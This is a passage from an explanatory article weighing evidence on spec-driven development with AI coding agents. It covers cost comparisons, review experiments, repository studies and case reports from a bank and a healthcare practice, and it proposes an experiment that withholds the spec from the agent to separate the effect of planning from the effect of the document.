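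The documented runs took about 10 minutes longer on average, but this comparison is rough because the two groups had different time limits and the averages cover only some of the completed runs.

The researchers had the system approve every plan automatically, so nobody read the documents. The scores were nearly equal, as the error model predicts for an unread draft, but this is not a strong test of the model because the AI judge had no client whose unstated wishes it could check. Supporters of spec-driven development can also fairly object that the experiment left out the human review they recommend.

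### What the extra tokens and time buy

Agarwal and colleagues found an anonymous Reddit post by a team that had compared spec-driven development with direct prompting. The spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." This is only one post, and a small improvement would be hard to prove in a single team's work.

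Many practitioners in the same study accepted higher spending on planning because they expected less rework and review later. One said the savings came from avoided rework, not from a smaller bill. Another found it unacceptable that 80% of the tokens went to planning.

As a hypothetical example, suppose direct prompting uses $10 of tokens on a feature and an engineer's time costs $60 an hour. If a spec triples the token use, it adds $20, so it must prevent 20 minutes of rework to pay for itself. If it also adds 22 minutes of review, it must prevent 42 minutes of rework. For most teams, engineers' time will probably cost more than tokens.

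The 22 minutes come from a small experiment in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off*. Five experienced reviewers looked for faults in two AI-written banking services. Each reviewed one service with its approved spec and design documents, and the other with only a list of the commands it offered. Reviews averaged 48 minutes with the documents and 27 without, and the reviewers found about 52% of the known faults either way.

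With the documents, they could link 81% of their findings to a particular requirement, compared with none when they had no requirements to cite. A bank that has to explain its decisions to a regulator may well think this worth the time, though a craft shop probably wouldn't.

The experiment may understate how much a spec helps reviewers. Most programmers already know that a transfer should not create money, so the reviewers without a spec knew much of what it contained. They could not have guessed that a particular shop accepts reviews only from verified buyers.

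### Comparisons between existing projects

Hill's *Does spec-driven development reduce defects?* (2026) covers far more work than these experiments, with 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. However, Hill identifies spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in a change's description. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these are not the spec files that tools like Spec Kit generate. A programmer could leave all of these signs without using an AI-drafted document. Hill's results therefore concern the older practice of linking code changes to written requirements, and cannot confirm or refute the claims made for AI-drafted specs.

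In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) scored specs written for AI agents in 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities, including completeness, consistency and lack of ambiguity. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits (saved changes) in the best-scoring third of repositories and 20.4% in the worst-scoring third.

This study compares projects with good and poor specs, so it can't show whether having a spec is better than having none. The better-specified projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 for the others, and larger teams may write better specs and better code for the same reasons. A lower share of bug-fix commits also doesn't necessarily mean fewer bugs. For example, 20 bug fixes are 20% of 100 commits but 11.8% of 170. Claudino and colleagues found mixed results when they measured the density of bugs and security vulnerabilities.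 They treat the associations in the study as ideas for further research.

### A refactoring that the agent specified and checked

The most impressive result for an AI-drafted spec comes from a single project. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change to a 717,725-line coding tool that Abenhaïm develops alone. When a user closed the panel that showed an AI's answer in progress, the tool stopped the answer. Abenhaïm wanted the answer to continue in the background and a reopened panel to look as if it had never been closed, with no text lost or repeated. So much of the code relied on the panel staying open that he considered a gradual change practically infeasible.

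The work went as follows:

1. Abenhaïm described the problem in ordinary language, and the agent wrote a spec that covered changes to 110 files. He only skimmed it.
2. In 14 sessions, the agent compared the spec with the existing code and corrected the spec about 85 times. The number of files grew to 160 as the agent found more code that depended on the panel. The last session found nothing to correct, so Abenhaïm froze the spec.
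3. The agent wrote the code in less than two and a half hours, then fixed the errors that the compiler and the automatic tests reported.
4. In 17 further sessions, the agent compared the code with the frozen spec and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped when two sessions in a row found nothing.

The agent had corrected about 201 defects by the time a person first ran the program, and nobody had reviewed the code. The total is approximate because the records for five sessions were incomplete, and Abenhaïm counted each of those sessions as five corrections. The program behaved as specified on its first run and in about thirty later sessions. The job took three days and cost $2,430 in model fees.

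This spec was unusually easy to check. Many of the facts that had to be right in it were already in the code, so the agent could look up, for example, whether a particular file relied on the open panel. The result was also easy to judge, because a reopened panel should match one that had stayed open. The client was the tool's developer. He had run into the problem himself, and his request specified details as small as a stop button that users could press only once.

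None of this would help much in deciding how to order the reviews on the craft shop's page. An agent could not learn which order the owner prefers by comparing that spec with the shop's code. Even Abenhaïm revised one decision about the interface after the release.

The 17 checks of the code also show why one good report is weak evidence. The fifth session found only two defects, but later sessions made 62 more corrections, ten of them in the fifteenth. Some of these corrections may have fixed faults that earlier ones introduced.

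Abenhaïm reports the result himself, and his company distributes the agent. He did not try another method on the same task, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because the code is private. Thirty sessions is also a short trial. A bug that appears in one session in twenty has about a 21% chance of not appearing in thirty sessions (0.95³⁰). Abenhaïm acknowledges such limits, and he has published more than 1,500 pages of logs and specifications.

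### Who supplied the missing requirements

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto et al., 2026) describes how an engineer and four AI agents built a digital signature service in nine weeks at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. The bank had planned eighteen weeks for a team of four. The engineer accepted 90% of the agents' code without structural changes, and testing before release found one defect. The project depended on an engineer who knew the organisation well.

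The plan is a generous baseline, because the same team had previously delivered four or five features in twelve weeks. At that pace, this project's five features might have taken twelve to fifteen weeks. One person still did the work faster than four people had done similar work before, though the features may not have been equally hard.

Agents drafted the specs, but the engineer had spent four years at the bank and could recognise when a draft was wrong. The specs most often left out undocumented rules for exchanging data with the bank's older systems. When a rule was missing, the generated code broke it, and fixing the code took more work than writing a fuller spec would have. The agents were more useful for general knowledge in fields the engineer knew less well, such as accessibility and interface design, although the one defect was an accessibility bug.

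*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling and payroll and helped with clinical notes. Her process was looser than Kiro's. She described a feature, approved or revised the agent's proposed approach, and tried the result in a private test version. This worked well for pages she could use and judge.

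It worked less well for things she couldn't see. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 90 of 100 checks passed and the other ten never ran, it would have shown 100%. Another monitor wrongly classified a long job as a failure and disrupted the platform with repeated repair attempts.

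She and her agents turned confirmed failures into new tests and rules, so part of the specification was written only after something had gone wrong. When Ferris and Bonilla later compared the checks with four outside security references, the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is a good result for someone without training, and it fits the evidence that AI is strongest on requirements that many products share. But the checks came from incidents and reviews rather than a first draft.

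Successes are more likely to be written up than failures. Abdo and Brom reduced this problem by including all nine features they ran with the final version of their workflow over about seven weeks. Five finished with all their planned tasks done.

### Better models, harder tasks and clearer thinking

Most of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said specs made agents more reliable. But AI models also improved while they were using specs, and the practitioners could not separate the two effects. One thought the improvement had "largely to do with models becoming so much better".

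In *GitHub Spec Kit*, Thoughtworks reported in April 2026 that some teams relied on steadily improving agents with little structure, while others favoured detailed specs. Farrag (2026) argues for the second approach in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, identifying specification discipline rather than model capability as the main limit on dependable AI-assisted software.

An experiment described by InfoQ suggests that how much a spec helps depends on the model. On a banking service task with twenty rules, working from a spec raised a weaker model's pass rate by about 21 percentage points but a stronger model's by only about 2, because the stronger model already passed nearly everything. Better models may therefore need less help with rules that are stated or widely known.

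Developers also choose which tasks get a spec. In the interviews, they mostly wrote specs for large features and prompted the agent directly for small changes and bugs. A simple comparison of work with and without specs would therefore compare hard tasks with easier ones, and could make specs look less useful than they are.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from thinking before delegating. If so, other habits that make people plan first should also help, such as using the planning modes in Cursor and Claude Code. InfoQ's article describes a similar effect in models. On short programming tasks, two strong models scored 59% when they wrote code immediately and 92% when they wrote a spec first. They scored 95% when they reasoned about unusual cases first without writing a spec. Without that last result, the 33-point gain would have seemed to come from the spec itself.

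On the harder banking task, how the weaker model used the spec seemed to matter. It scored 23.8% when it wrote code directly, and the same when a single prompt asked for a spec and then code. It scored 45% when it wrote the spec first and then built from it in a separate step. However, that method gave the model a second pass at the work, and the sample was too small to rule out chance.

### An experiment with a withheld spec

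Agarwal and colleagues propose a three-way experiment that would separate the effect of thinking through a spec from the effect of giving it to the agent. If developers do better after writing a spec that the agent never sees than with no spec, the gain must come from their thinking. Any further gain when the agent receives the spec must come from the document.

These invented results, as the share of finished work that clients accept, show how to read the outcome:

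| No spec | Spec withheld | Spec given to the agent | Gain from thinking | Gain from the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 20 points | None |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | None | 20 points |
| 50% | 65% | 70% | 15 points | 5 points |

Comparing only the first and third conditions would show a gain of 20 points in every row. Agarwal and colleagues would also repeat the tasks with different model versions, which would show whether either gain shrinks as models improve.

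In the withheld condition, it would be hard to keep the spec from the agent. A developer who has just written a spec will give the agent better instructions, which is part of the effect under study. But if she pastes in whole paragraphs, the agent has effectively received the spec, so researchers would have to check the prompts for copied text.

To test the argument that AI drafts can close the gaps with little effort, the experiment would also need groups that start from an AI draft. One group could read and correct the draft before the agent receives it, and another could approve it unread. If the readers did as well as the developers who wrote their own specs, reading and correcting a draft would be a good substitute for writing one. If they did little better than the group with no spec, AI drafting would have removed the work that produced the benefit.

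The people who asked for the software should judge the results, ideally after using it for a while, because tests that researchers write in advance would miss any preference a client forms only on seeing the finished page.
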